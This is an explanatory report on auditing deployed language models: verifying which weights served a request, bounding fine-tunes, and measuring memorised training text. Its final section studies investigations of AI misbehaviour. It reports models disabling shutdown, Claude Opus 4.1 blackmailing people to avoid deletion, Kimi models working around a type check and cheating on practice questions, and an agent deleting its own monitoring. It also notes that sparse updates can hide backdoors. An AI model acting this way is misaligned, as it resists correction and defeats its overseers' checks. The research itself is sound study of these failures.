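3. The serving software hashes the weights as it loads them and adds that hash to the record too.

4. The customer sends a random number. The processor signs this number together with the measurement, so the provider can't reuse an old statement. The signed statement also contains the public key for an encrypted connection.

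5. The customer's program checks the signature and certificate, compares the measurement with the expected value, and sends the prompt over that connection. Only the attested machine can read the prompt.

Step 3 is the weak point, because a dishonest program could hash the advertised weights and then answer with different ones. Someone the customer trusts therefore has to inspect the serving software's source code and confirm that it produces the expected measurement. The customer needs the hash of the weights but not the weights themselves.

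Attestation has a low overhead. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which the protected mode reduced throughput by 2.9 per cent when the server handled 64 requests at once, and by 15.4 per cent when it handled one. But the customer has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could forge a statement about any model. Song also says that GPU attestation does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so it would not cover requests that a company serves on those chips.

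Attestation can also control who can run a model. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key on a separate server, which releases it only to a machine with an approved measurement. The Weight Custody Manifest, published in September 2026, releases keys this way. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on related tools for protecting model weights and users' data. Releasing the key only to an approved machine protects the weights from theft, but a customer learns nothing from it about her own request unless she can check the machine's attestation herself.

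### Recomputation

An auditor who has the weights can rerun a sample of requests and compare the results with what the provider returned. Rounding differences rule out an exact match, so she has to allow for small discrepancies. She can feed the prompt and the finished reply through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating the reply one token at a time.

*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a check on the model's activations:

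1. While generating the reply, the provider takes the largest activation values from the end of the model and encodes them as a polynomial. This fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.

2. The auditor runs the same prompt and reply through her own copy of the weights.

3. She compares her activations with the fingerprint and accepts the reply if the differences are small enough to be rounding.

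Storing the activations in full would take far more space. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token at this point, so 32 tokens would take 262 KB at two bytes per activation, which is the figure *TOPLOC* gives for comparison. In its developers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU.

Those tests can miss a provider that generates the reply with a cheaper model, runs it once through the advertised model, and submits the activations from that run. This works because the activations depend on the text and the weights that process it, regardless of which model wrote the text. Song calls this laundering. An auditor can counter it by also checking how the provider chose each token.

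Token-DiFR, one of two checks in *DiFR*, does this by fixing the random seed. Software can pick a token at random by adding a random number gᵢ to each token's score and taking the highest total:

token = the i with the largest zᵢ/T + gᵢ

The seed determines every gᵢ, so an auditor with the seed and the weights can repeat the choice. Suppose token A's total is 2.10 and token B's is 2.09. If the provider returned B, the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If the provider returned a token with a total of −3, the gap is 5.1, so the provider probably used a different model or different settings.

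Token-DiFR needs no change to ordinary serving software, but it is most reliable on batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. At that size it tests the batch as a whole, so it can't identify which reply was at fault. The other check, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations, can detect a small deviation using a single token, and doesn't need the seed. The paper recommends using both where the stakes are high, which makes sense because Token-DiFR checks the choice of tokens and Activation-DiFR checks the model's calculation.

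As with the blocks of a quantised file, the auditor can check a random sample of replies. If a provider cheats on 1 per cent of its replies, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad reply. The provider must not know which replies she will choose, and must hand over any fingerprints before she chooses.

The main obstacle is access, because the auditor needs the weights, the full prompt (including any hidden instructions) and, for Token-DiFR, the seed. An ordinary customer of a closed model has none of these. A provider could give them to a regulator or a contracted evaluator, whom the customer would then have to trust. Verde is another arrangement, in which several parties run the same request and a referee settles disagreements. It works if at least one party is honest, but Song reports that Verde's exactly repeatable arithmetic slows inference by 58 to 98 per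 cent on a single GPU.

### Zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For a language model, the statement is

y = F(W, x), where C = Commit(W)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, W is the weights, and F is the model's calculation. C is a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider publishes C once. After answering a request, it uses the weights to generate a proof, and the customer checks the proof against C, x and y. If someone changed the weights or the reply, the check should fail.

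The customer can check the work without repeating it because testing a calculation is often easier than doing it. Suppose the provider multiplies two matrices, A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns, and claims that the product is D. Doing the multiplication takes about 69 billion individual multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

A(Br) = Dr

The test takes about 50 million multiplications. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a wrong D passes with probability at most 1/p. For a 31-bit prime, that is about one in two billion. Real proof systems use more elaborate tests based on the same idea, and the provider commits to the matrices instead of showing them.

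Such tests need exact arithmetic, which rounding differences prevent in ordinary floating-point inference, as Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable*. Proof systems therefore usually replace the model with an integer-only version that specifies every rounding step.

#### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype developed with academic and industry collaborators. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), proofs of inference would let users detect substitution or tampering, and could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

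The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these figures:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
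| Size of the commitment | 6.5 MB |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Proving speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| GPU time compared with ordinary serving software | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

At that speed, a 1,024-token request needs about nine seconds of GPU time. Solberg notes that the prover handled requests in batches of 24, so a whole batch would take nearly four minutes. The baseline in the last row is the time ordinary software takes to process a prompt, which is faster per token than writing a reply. The prover is still much faster than earlier systems. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure for one of them, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours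 to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

The integer version is a poor match for ordinary inference. Solberg reports that its most likely next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. At the lower rate, if the differences were independent, the chance that a 100-token reply would match throughout is 0.932¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 1,100. The researchers also scored 192 replies that ordinary floating-point software had generated, and none matched the integer model's top choice at every position, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. A provider would therefore have to serve the integer version for honest replies to pass the strict test, and couldn't just add FlashProve to an existing service.

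FlashProve also has a looser test that accepts tokens other than the top choice, within set limits. Passing it shows that the reply was plausible under the committed model, but not that this model generated it. A similar model that is cheaper to run might produce text that passes.

The customer also has to check what a proof covers. By default it covers only the token that follows the text in the window, though an optional setting covers every token of a reply. Solberg points out that if the provider cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply. FlashProve works only with contexts of up to 1,024 tokens, with models of the same general type as Maverick, and without random sampling. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and Infobae adds that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights.

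The researchers proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but Help Net Security reports that they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. The faster of the two checking programs, written in C++, has no formal guarantee, although it agreed with the Lean program on every test proof. Ticong warns that a customer needs to get the commitment from a trusted source other than the service, as with a published hash.

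#### Other proof systems

Solberg's system, Sable, proves a whole reply, including random sampling and the point at which the reply stops. On one GPU, it took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, and proofs generally took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Its integer version of the model matched the 16-bit version's top choice at only 86.3 per cent of positions. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so for now it suits open models.

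Song, an independent researcher, tries to avoid the integer version with a system called FlashProve-Next. The provider serves the model normally, records its intermediate results, and then proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation are correct to within a rounding tolerance. If at least half of the calculation is wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss the errors is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even if a provider made 2⁶⁴ attempts to get a selection that misses the errors, its probability of success would be below 2⁻⁴⁰.

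Those default settings don't guarantee catching a provider that skips just under half of the work. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as switching to a smaller model, would affect nearly all of the work. An auditor can lower the threshold, but proving then takes more computation. With lighter settings on a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, proving still took about 103 times as long as inference, so Song suggests proving about 1 per cent of replies.

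### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the checker must trust | Cost | Whether closed weights stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, the firmware and the measured software | 2.9 to 15.4 per cent less throughput on an H100 | Yes, since the customer needs only a hash |
| TOPLOC | The auditor, and a rounding tolerance set by experiment | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus one pass through the model for each reply checked | Not from the auditor |
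| Token-DiFR | The auditor, the tolerance and the seed | Rerunning 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for each batch | Not from the auditor |
| FlashProve | The cryptography, the checking program and the source of the commitment | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time of processing the prompt | Yes, apart from a possible timing leak |
| Sable | The same as for FlashProve | 41 to 50 times the computing time | No, after enough proofs |
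| FlashProve-Next | The same, plus the rounding tolerances and the threshold | About 103 times the inference time on a small model | Intended, but the proof of secrecy is incomplete for the version timed |

Attestation is the only one of these methods that a provider of closed models could plausibly apply to every request today. Recomputation is a good choice for an evaluator or regulator if the provider is willing to give them the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs require much less trust, but they currently take so much computation that a provider could use them only for a small sample of requests. The strict version also works only if the provider serves the integer model.

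### Proving that a fine-tune stayed within limits

A provider may want to prove something about weights that it has changed. Suppose a regulator has approved a base model and allows only small updates. The provider could use the method in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) to show that the new weights, W\*, are close enough to the approved ones, W₀, without revealing the new weights. If Δ = W\* − W₀, the provider can prove one of three kinds of limit:

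| Limit | Formal condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | ‖Δ‖_F = √(Σ Δᵢⱼ²) ≤ ε | The total size of the changes is at most ε |
| Rank | rank(Δ) ≤ r | The change is a sum of at most r simple parts, as with a low-rank adapter |
| Sparsity | ‖Δ‖₀ ≤ k | At most k weights changed |

The size of the proof depends on the kind of update, not the number of parameters. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, a 1.7 MB proof covered 73 blocks of parameters and took 10.5 milliseconds to check. Sending the weights would have taken 216 MB. The paper also proves that short proofs with this kind of statistical guarantee are impossible for updates with no such structure.

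A small change in the weights can still be harmful. The paper gives a limit on how far the outputs can move:

‖f(x; W\*) − f(x; W₀)‖ ≤ Lε

L is the most the model can magnify a change in its weights. If L is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, the outputs can move by up to 10. At a temperature of 1, raising one token's score by that much could turn a refusal into compliance. According to the paper, the limit can be conservative, so the real effect may be much smaller, but a regulator can't rely on that.

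Limits on rank and sparsity don't rule out a backdoor either. An attacker can add a rank-one update σuvᵀ and try to choose v so that only the trigger has a large effect. A limit loose enough for a typical rank-16 adapter would allow this. A rule that at most 1 per cent of weights may change would also allow the BadEngram backdoor, which altered about 0.02 per cent. The paper lists a stronger link between limits on weights and behaviour as an open problem.

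The GPT-2 prototype also depends on a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret values and must then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Other cryptographic methods need no trusted setup but produce larger proofs. A valid proof covers only the weights the provider committed to. To know that those weights produced the response to her request, the customer would still need attestation or a proof of inference tied to the same commitment.

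## Detecting memorised training data

An examiner can know which weights produced a reply without knowing what training text those weights retain. A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode the passage closely enough to reproduce it. The passage could be a patient's medical record or a chapter of a copyrighted novel. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorised passage. Extraction tests tend to underestimate memorisation because they miss some memorised passages.

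Researchers use four measures, which answer different questions.

| Measure | Question | What the examiner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction from a prefix | Does the model continue a known passage word for word? | The passage and the model's text output |
| Probability of reproduction | How often would it do so? | The passage and token probabilities, or many attempts |
| Exposure | Does the model favour a planted string over similar strings? | A string planted before training, and token probabilities |
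| Membership inference | Was this text in the training data? | Usually token probabilities, plus other models or texts for comparison |

### Extraction from a prefix

In the standard test, the examiner takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Short matches can happen by chance, so the field sets a minimum length, which *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompt also must not contain the answer. If it includes the first line of a novel, a chatbot that repeats the line may only be copying it.

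The test usually uses greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token, but this can miss a memorised passage. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. The first 36 tokens of the model's continuation were correct, but the correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the rest of the text no longer matched the passage. When the software instead chose randomly from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, weighted by probability, the model had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the whole passage.

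### The probability of reproducing a passage

For a 50-token continuation z, the chance of an exact match in one attempt is the product of the token probabilities:

p_z = P(z₁ | prefix) × P(z₂ | prefix, z₁) × … × P(z₅₀ | prefix, z₁ … z₄₉)

An examiner with token probabilities can calculate this in one pass through the model, without generating any text. The chance of at least one match in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ. For this to reach a chosen level p, the number of attempts must satisfy

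n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

| Probability of each token | Chance of a match per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36% | 7 |
| 0.90 | 0.90⁵⁰, or about 0.5% | 580 |

One failed attempt therefore proves little, because the model fails 64 per cent of the time in the first case and more than 99 per cent of the time in the second. Three hundred failures in a row would be good evidence that the chance of success is below about 1 per cent, but only for that prefix and those sampling settings.

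Requiring an exact match also leaves out near copies. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), Llama 1 13B had a 14.3 per cent chance of continuing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but counting just two slightly different versions raised this to 35.8 per cent. There are too many near copies to check them all, since changing up to two tokens in 50 gives more than a trillion versions. Estimating the chance by repeated sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage.

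The method keeps the 20 or so most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the final ones that are close enough to the original. The true probability of generating a close match is at least this total, and the calculation takes about as much computation as 20 attempts. For OLMo 2 32B, the method raised the share of Wikipedia passages that counted as extractable from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent.

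### Books in open-weight models

An average over random passages can hide heavy memorisation of a few works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured books individually in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They started a new test every ten characters, giving the model 50 tokens from the book and calculating the probability that it would generate the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent.

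Most models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of some popular titles. About 0.6 per cent of random Books3 passages were extractable from it, but extractable passages covered about 96 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows how coverage depends on the model, book and threshold. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books for training.

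| Model | Book | Share covered at 1% or more per attempt | Share covered at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

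Every test supplied 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage doesn't by itself mean that a user could obtain the book. The researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. It produced nearly the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

The study also included negative controls, which are tests on text that the model can't have memorised. For books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely copied passages, such as verses from the King James Bible. These results are strong evidence that the method rarely counts chance matches as memorisation.

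The results don't give a rate for books in general, because the researchers chose half of the 200 deliberately, including popular titles. A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one, because using longer prefixes can raise it. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prefixes but nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prefixes.

### Books in commercial services

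Commercial services usually return only text and often refuse to reproduce books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these services in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening from a book and, if the model's continuation was roughly correct, repeatedly asked for more. They measured how much of the book appeared in long, nearly exact stretches of the output. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

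| Model | Share of the book extracted | Did the researchers have to overcome refusals first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These figures show that safeguards did not reliably prevent extraction, but they can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed between models. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, which could equally be due to stronger refusal or weaker memorisation. Most experiments on the 11 copyrighted books tested extracted no more than 10 per cent of a book. All four developers have since released newer models, which may give different results.

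### Planted test strings

A developer can test for memorisation by planting canaries, made-up strings such as false identification codes, in the training data. Exposure measures how strongly the trained model favours a canary over similar strings that it never saw. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) defines it as

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

The candidates are all the strings in the comparison, and the one to which the model assigns the highest probability has rank 1. With 1,024 candidates, a canary at rank 1 has an exposure of 10. A canary at rank 512 has an exposure of 1, which is typical if the model has memorised nothing. The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, so examiners can't directly compare scores from tests of different sizes.

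Exposure can detect memorisation too weak to appear in generated text, so *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses it alongside extraction when testing fine-tuned models. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) describes a typical audit, in which researchers planted 20 false network identifiers, called canaries, ten times each among 3,000 genuine records. They compared each canary with 100 other identifiers in the same format, so it could not rank highly just because the model had learned the format.

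The highest possible exposure in that design is about 6.7. A given canary would reach it by chance once in 101 cases, but with 20 canaries there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one would. An examiner should therefore look at all the canaries together. The method cannot be used on a model already trained without canaries.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is used to determine whether a particular text was in the training data, even if the model can't reproduce it. A simple test checks whether the model assigns the text an unusually high probability. But any model will assign a high probability to a cliché, so better tests compare the model with reference models, some trained on the text and some not.

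Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Most experiments used 128 of these for each model under test. They measured the attacks' success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

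When the tested models were trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model scored 0.553. Repetition made the texts easier to identify. Training a small model twice on half the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

Scores this low can't show that a particular document was in the training data. An outside examiner would usually do worse, because she can't afford to train 128 copies of a commercial model. Membership scores also didn't correlate with extraction in this study, so a low score doesn't mean the model can't reproduce the text.

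#### Differences in date and topic

Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8, but many of them used texts from before the model's training cutoff as members of the training data and later texts as non-members. The two groups differed in date and often in topic, so a test could separate them by their references to recent events without detecting anything about the model's training. Hayes and colleagues note that when researchers removed this difference, many of the tests barely beat guessing.

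The best remedy is to choose members at random. Hayes and colleagues trained each model on a random half of a pool of texts, so members and non-members differed only by chance. Canaries with comparison strings in the same format do the same on a smaller scale. *Blackbox Model Provenance*, discussed earlier, relies on the random order of the training data instead.

A claimant who suspects that a company trained on her articles rarely has a random split between articles used in training and articles left out. She could compare published articles with unpublished ones from the same period and on the same subjects. She should also check whether a program that never queries the model can distinguish the two groups. If it can, a high membership score may reflect only the difference between the groups.

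Testing a whole collection is more promising than testing one document. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that newer methods combine weak signals from many texts. Combining texts doesn't remove the bias caused by their dates, though, because every text in the collection may share it.

A long extracted passage is much stronger evidence that the words were in the training data, but it doesn't identify the copy the developer used. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tried to show that several commercial models had learned from complete pirated books. About 90 per cent of the extracted passages longer than 150 words were absent from two large collections of web text. That fell to about 13 per cent when the researchers ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, so most of the passages could have come from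 web pages.

### Comparing versions of a model

Models can memorise text during fine-tuning. *FictionalQA* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents, which no earlier training data could have contained. Before fine-tuning, the models almost never completed the documents word for word. With repeated training they learned to do so, while their score on similar documents held back from training stayed near zero.

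Fine-tuning can also make text from earlier training easier to extract. Cooper describes how researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had learned earlier. Small changes in token probabilities can have a large effect on extraction. If fine-tuning raises each token's probability from 0.90 to 0.98, the chance of reproducing a 50-token passage rises about 70-fold.

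The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then tested them on books left out of the fine-tuning. They reported that the models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 per cent of a book, including single passages of more than 460 words.

Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction but rejects the percentages, for good reasons. The measure counted any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. The prompts contained detailed summaries, so a model could rebuild short phrases from the words in them. The researchers did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training. GPT-4o fine-tuned on synthetic stories, which the researchers treated as producing almost no extraction, still scored 19.4 per cent on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

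A later version of the paper gives the lengths of the matches. In tests on authors whose books were not in the fine-tuning data, 76.6 per cent of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent were in runs of 50 or more. Some books were exceptions, and runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in GPT-4o's output. The later version also adds controls using unrelated books, which help rule out coincidence but not the effect of the summaries.

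Liu and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The base model scored up to 92.0 per cent on their measure, the chat version between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent, and a fine-tune of the chat version between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. This suggests that chat training made the memorised text harder to extract without erasing it. Fine-tuning on novels may also have made the model better at rebuilding passages from summaries, so it probably recovered less memorised text than the scores suggest.

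An examiner can avoid these problems by testing every version on a fixed set of passages:

1. Choose the passages before testing. Include sensitive training text and similar text that none of the versions can have seen.

2. Fix the prefixes, sampling settings and rule for counting a match. Mark the start and end of each passage by character, because versions with different tokenizers may divide it into different numbers of tokens.

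3. Calculate p_z for each passage in each version. If the service returns only text, make the same number of attempts on each version and count the matches.

4. Compare the versions passage by passage, since an average can hide a large rise in one of them. If the unseen text has also become more probable, the newer version may simply be better at predicting that kind of writing.

This comparison shows whether particular passages have become easier to obtain, which general drift testing does not. The newer version isn't always safer. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 models had typically memorised more of specific books than Llama 2 models of similar size, which had memorised more than Llama 1 models.

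### What output filters record

An output filter checks the model's text before the user receives it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, sometimes returned an empty answer with the label "RECITATION", the title of a book and the position of the matching text. A provider's log of such events can show which works the model started to reproduce in ordinary use, while a test with chosen prefixes shows what the model can reproduce even if no customer has asked for it.

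An empty filter log is weak evidence that a model has memorised nothing. Users may not have asked for the texts it memorised, or the filter's list may not have included them. Filters that look for exact matches can also miss near copies. If less memorised text can be extracted after an update, the provider may have added a filter without changing the weights. The examiner would need access to the unfiltered output to check this.

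Liu and colleagues argue that Gemini's filter implies that Google keeps copies of the books in its serving system. Google may do so, but the filter could probably use a list of hashes of short passages instead.

### Evidence of memorisation in court

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, in its case against OpenAI. GEMA had shown that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs when users simply asked for them. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. The court therefore didn't need membership inference. It compared the outputs with the originals and concluded that the matches were too long and complex to be chance.

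The court held that memorising the lyrics in the weights was a form of copying. GEMA did not have to identify where in the weights the lyrics were stored. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes the judgment's description of the token probabilities as "often close to 100%". If each token had a probability of 99 per cent, the model would reproduce a 50-token passage in about 61 per cent of attempts. The court also rejected OpenAI's reliance on the copyright exception for text and data mining.

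The court granted an injunction and upheld claims for information and damages, but dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the writers' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that compliance may involve filters, licences or retraining. A filter would stop the lyrics from appearing in outputs but leave them in the weights, and the court regarded lyrics stored there as copies too.

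The ruling covers only those nine lyrics and is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026). According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), the company argues that its models learn statistical patterns and do not store copies that users can retrieve.

The same court ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. According to Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright by AI music firm*, GEMA showed that Suno's outputs largely matched the melody, harmony and rhythm of the songs at issue. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared memorisation in a model to storing a picture as a JPEG or a song as an MP3, which loses some detail but still makes a copy. Suno said it was considering an appeal.

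Britain's High Court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image model in November 2025, finding in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion did not store its training data. Liu and colleagues, who include a copyright scholar, think evidence of copies in the weights might have changed the result.

Two US judges ruled in 2025 that training on books could be fair use, a defence to copyright infringement. Ahmed and colleagues point out that in both cases, *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*, the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. The US Copyright Office said in a May 2025 report that one of the four fair-use factors weighs less heavily against a developer whose safeguards prevent infringing output. Extraction tests can help assess whether those safeguards work.

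Measurements of individual books could help either side in a copyright case. Llama 3.1 70B's heavy memorisation of *Harry Potter* would support a claim by that book's copyright owner, but the result for *Sandman Slim* would give its author, Kadrey, little help. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are poorly suited to claims about memorisation, because memorisation varies so much between books. Cooper also reports that current and prospective plaintiffs have asked him about citing the disputed 85 to 90 per cent figures. A defendant's expert could challenge those figures by asking what the same procedure would score on a book the model had never seen.

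## Investigating why a deployed model took an action

A coding agent is a model that writes and runs code on its own. When a company's coding agent deletes the code that monitors it, it may have mistaken that code for a fault that slowed the program down, misread an instruction as permission, or known that its developers would object and gone ahead anyway. Alignment researchers call this misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's wishes, and a mistake if it didn't realise it was causing harm.

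The right remedy depends on the cause. If the agent was confused, a filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them should be enough. If an instruction was ambiguous, the company can rewrite it. But an agent that knowingly removed its monitoring might also bypass the filter, so the company would need stronger and more expensive restrictions.

Investigators have often found a less alarming explanation than the one they first suspected:

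| Action | Suspected motive | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after testers planted defamatory stories about Anthropic | Deception | It treated the stories as an attempt to manipulate it, which training had taught it to ignore |
| Models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism | Self-preservation | They stopped doing so when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown came first |
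| Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it | Self-preservation | Removing an instruction to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals cut the rate from 86 to 18 per cent |
| Kimi K2 Thinking wrote the answers to practice questions into a prompt it was meant to improve | Cheating | It stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this |

Researchers collected these cases to show that motives need investigating, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often an alarming action is innocent. The blackmail case is also only partly explained, since 18 per cent is still a high rate.

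### The investigation protocol

*Model Incrimination* describes a protocol for such investigations and tries it on six artificial tasks in which models behave suspiciously. The protocol itself consists of reading the model's reasoning and then testing possible explanations. Both depend on having a record of the incident, so a full investigation has four steps:

1. Preserve the incident and replay it. The investigator needs the transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. She reruns the model from the same starting point many times to see how often it repeats the action. If it does so in 13 per cent of runs, ten replays will miss the behaviour altogether about a quarter of the time.

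2. Read the chain of thought and list possible explanations. At this stage, the text only supplies ideas to test.

3. Test each explanation with counterfactuals. The investigator changes one part of the situation, reruns the model and compares the rates. If the coding agent deleted its monitoring code to save time, it should do so less often when that code runs quickly.

4. Look for agreement between independent tests. Nobody can look up a model's true motive, so several kinds of evidence that point the same way are the best available substitute.

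The researchers first called this work "model incrimination" and later adopted the more neutral "model forensics", which suits an investigation that may clear the model.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type errors

In one of the paper's cases, the researchers asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a software library and then save a small change. The check looks for type errors, such as using text where the program expects a number, and blocks any change while errors remain. The library already contained many errors, so the model had to either fix them all or violate its instructions by working around the check. It worked around the check in 13 per cent of runs.

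The model often remarked in its chain of thought that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. That suggested laziness, which the researchers tested in two ways. They first reduced the number of errors, and the workaround rate fell smoothly. A lazy model would behave this way, but so might a model that honestly thought a huge repair job was outside its task. They therefore asked the model what should be done in the same situation, without presenting it as the model's own task. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised against fixing the errors, but it never did.

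The researchers next tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove, since a model that knew might try to hide what it had done. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would reveal it. The model did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the work properly.

The evidence for laziness is good, but finding no concealment is much weaker evidence of innocence. The model may have recognised the test, or may not have realised that the narrow option would protect it. It may also have been willing to break an instruction but unwilling to hide having done so. *Model Incrimination* therefore treats this result as an absence of evidence and leaves open whether the model believed it was acting against the user's wishes.

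### Kimi K2.5 and the funding email

Aditya and Gerson investigated a case with several motives. They asked a later model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email seeking investment in a drone company. The company's documents included a legal review showing that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product to surveil an ethnic minority. In 65 per cent of runs, the model disclosed concerns in the email to investors, although its instructions were to make the pitch as compelling as possible.

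The researchers then changed the documents and the prompt:

| Change | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Replace the surveillance with harmless content | 0% |
| Make the surveillance about vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| Remove the statement that the workflow is automated and people rarely check the logs | 51% |
| State that investors face no risk | 54% |
| State that the operations are lawful | 56% |
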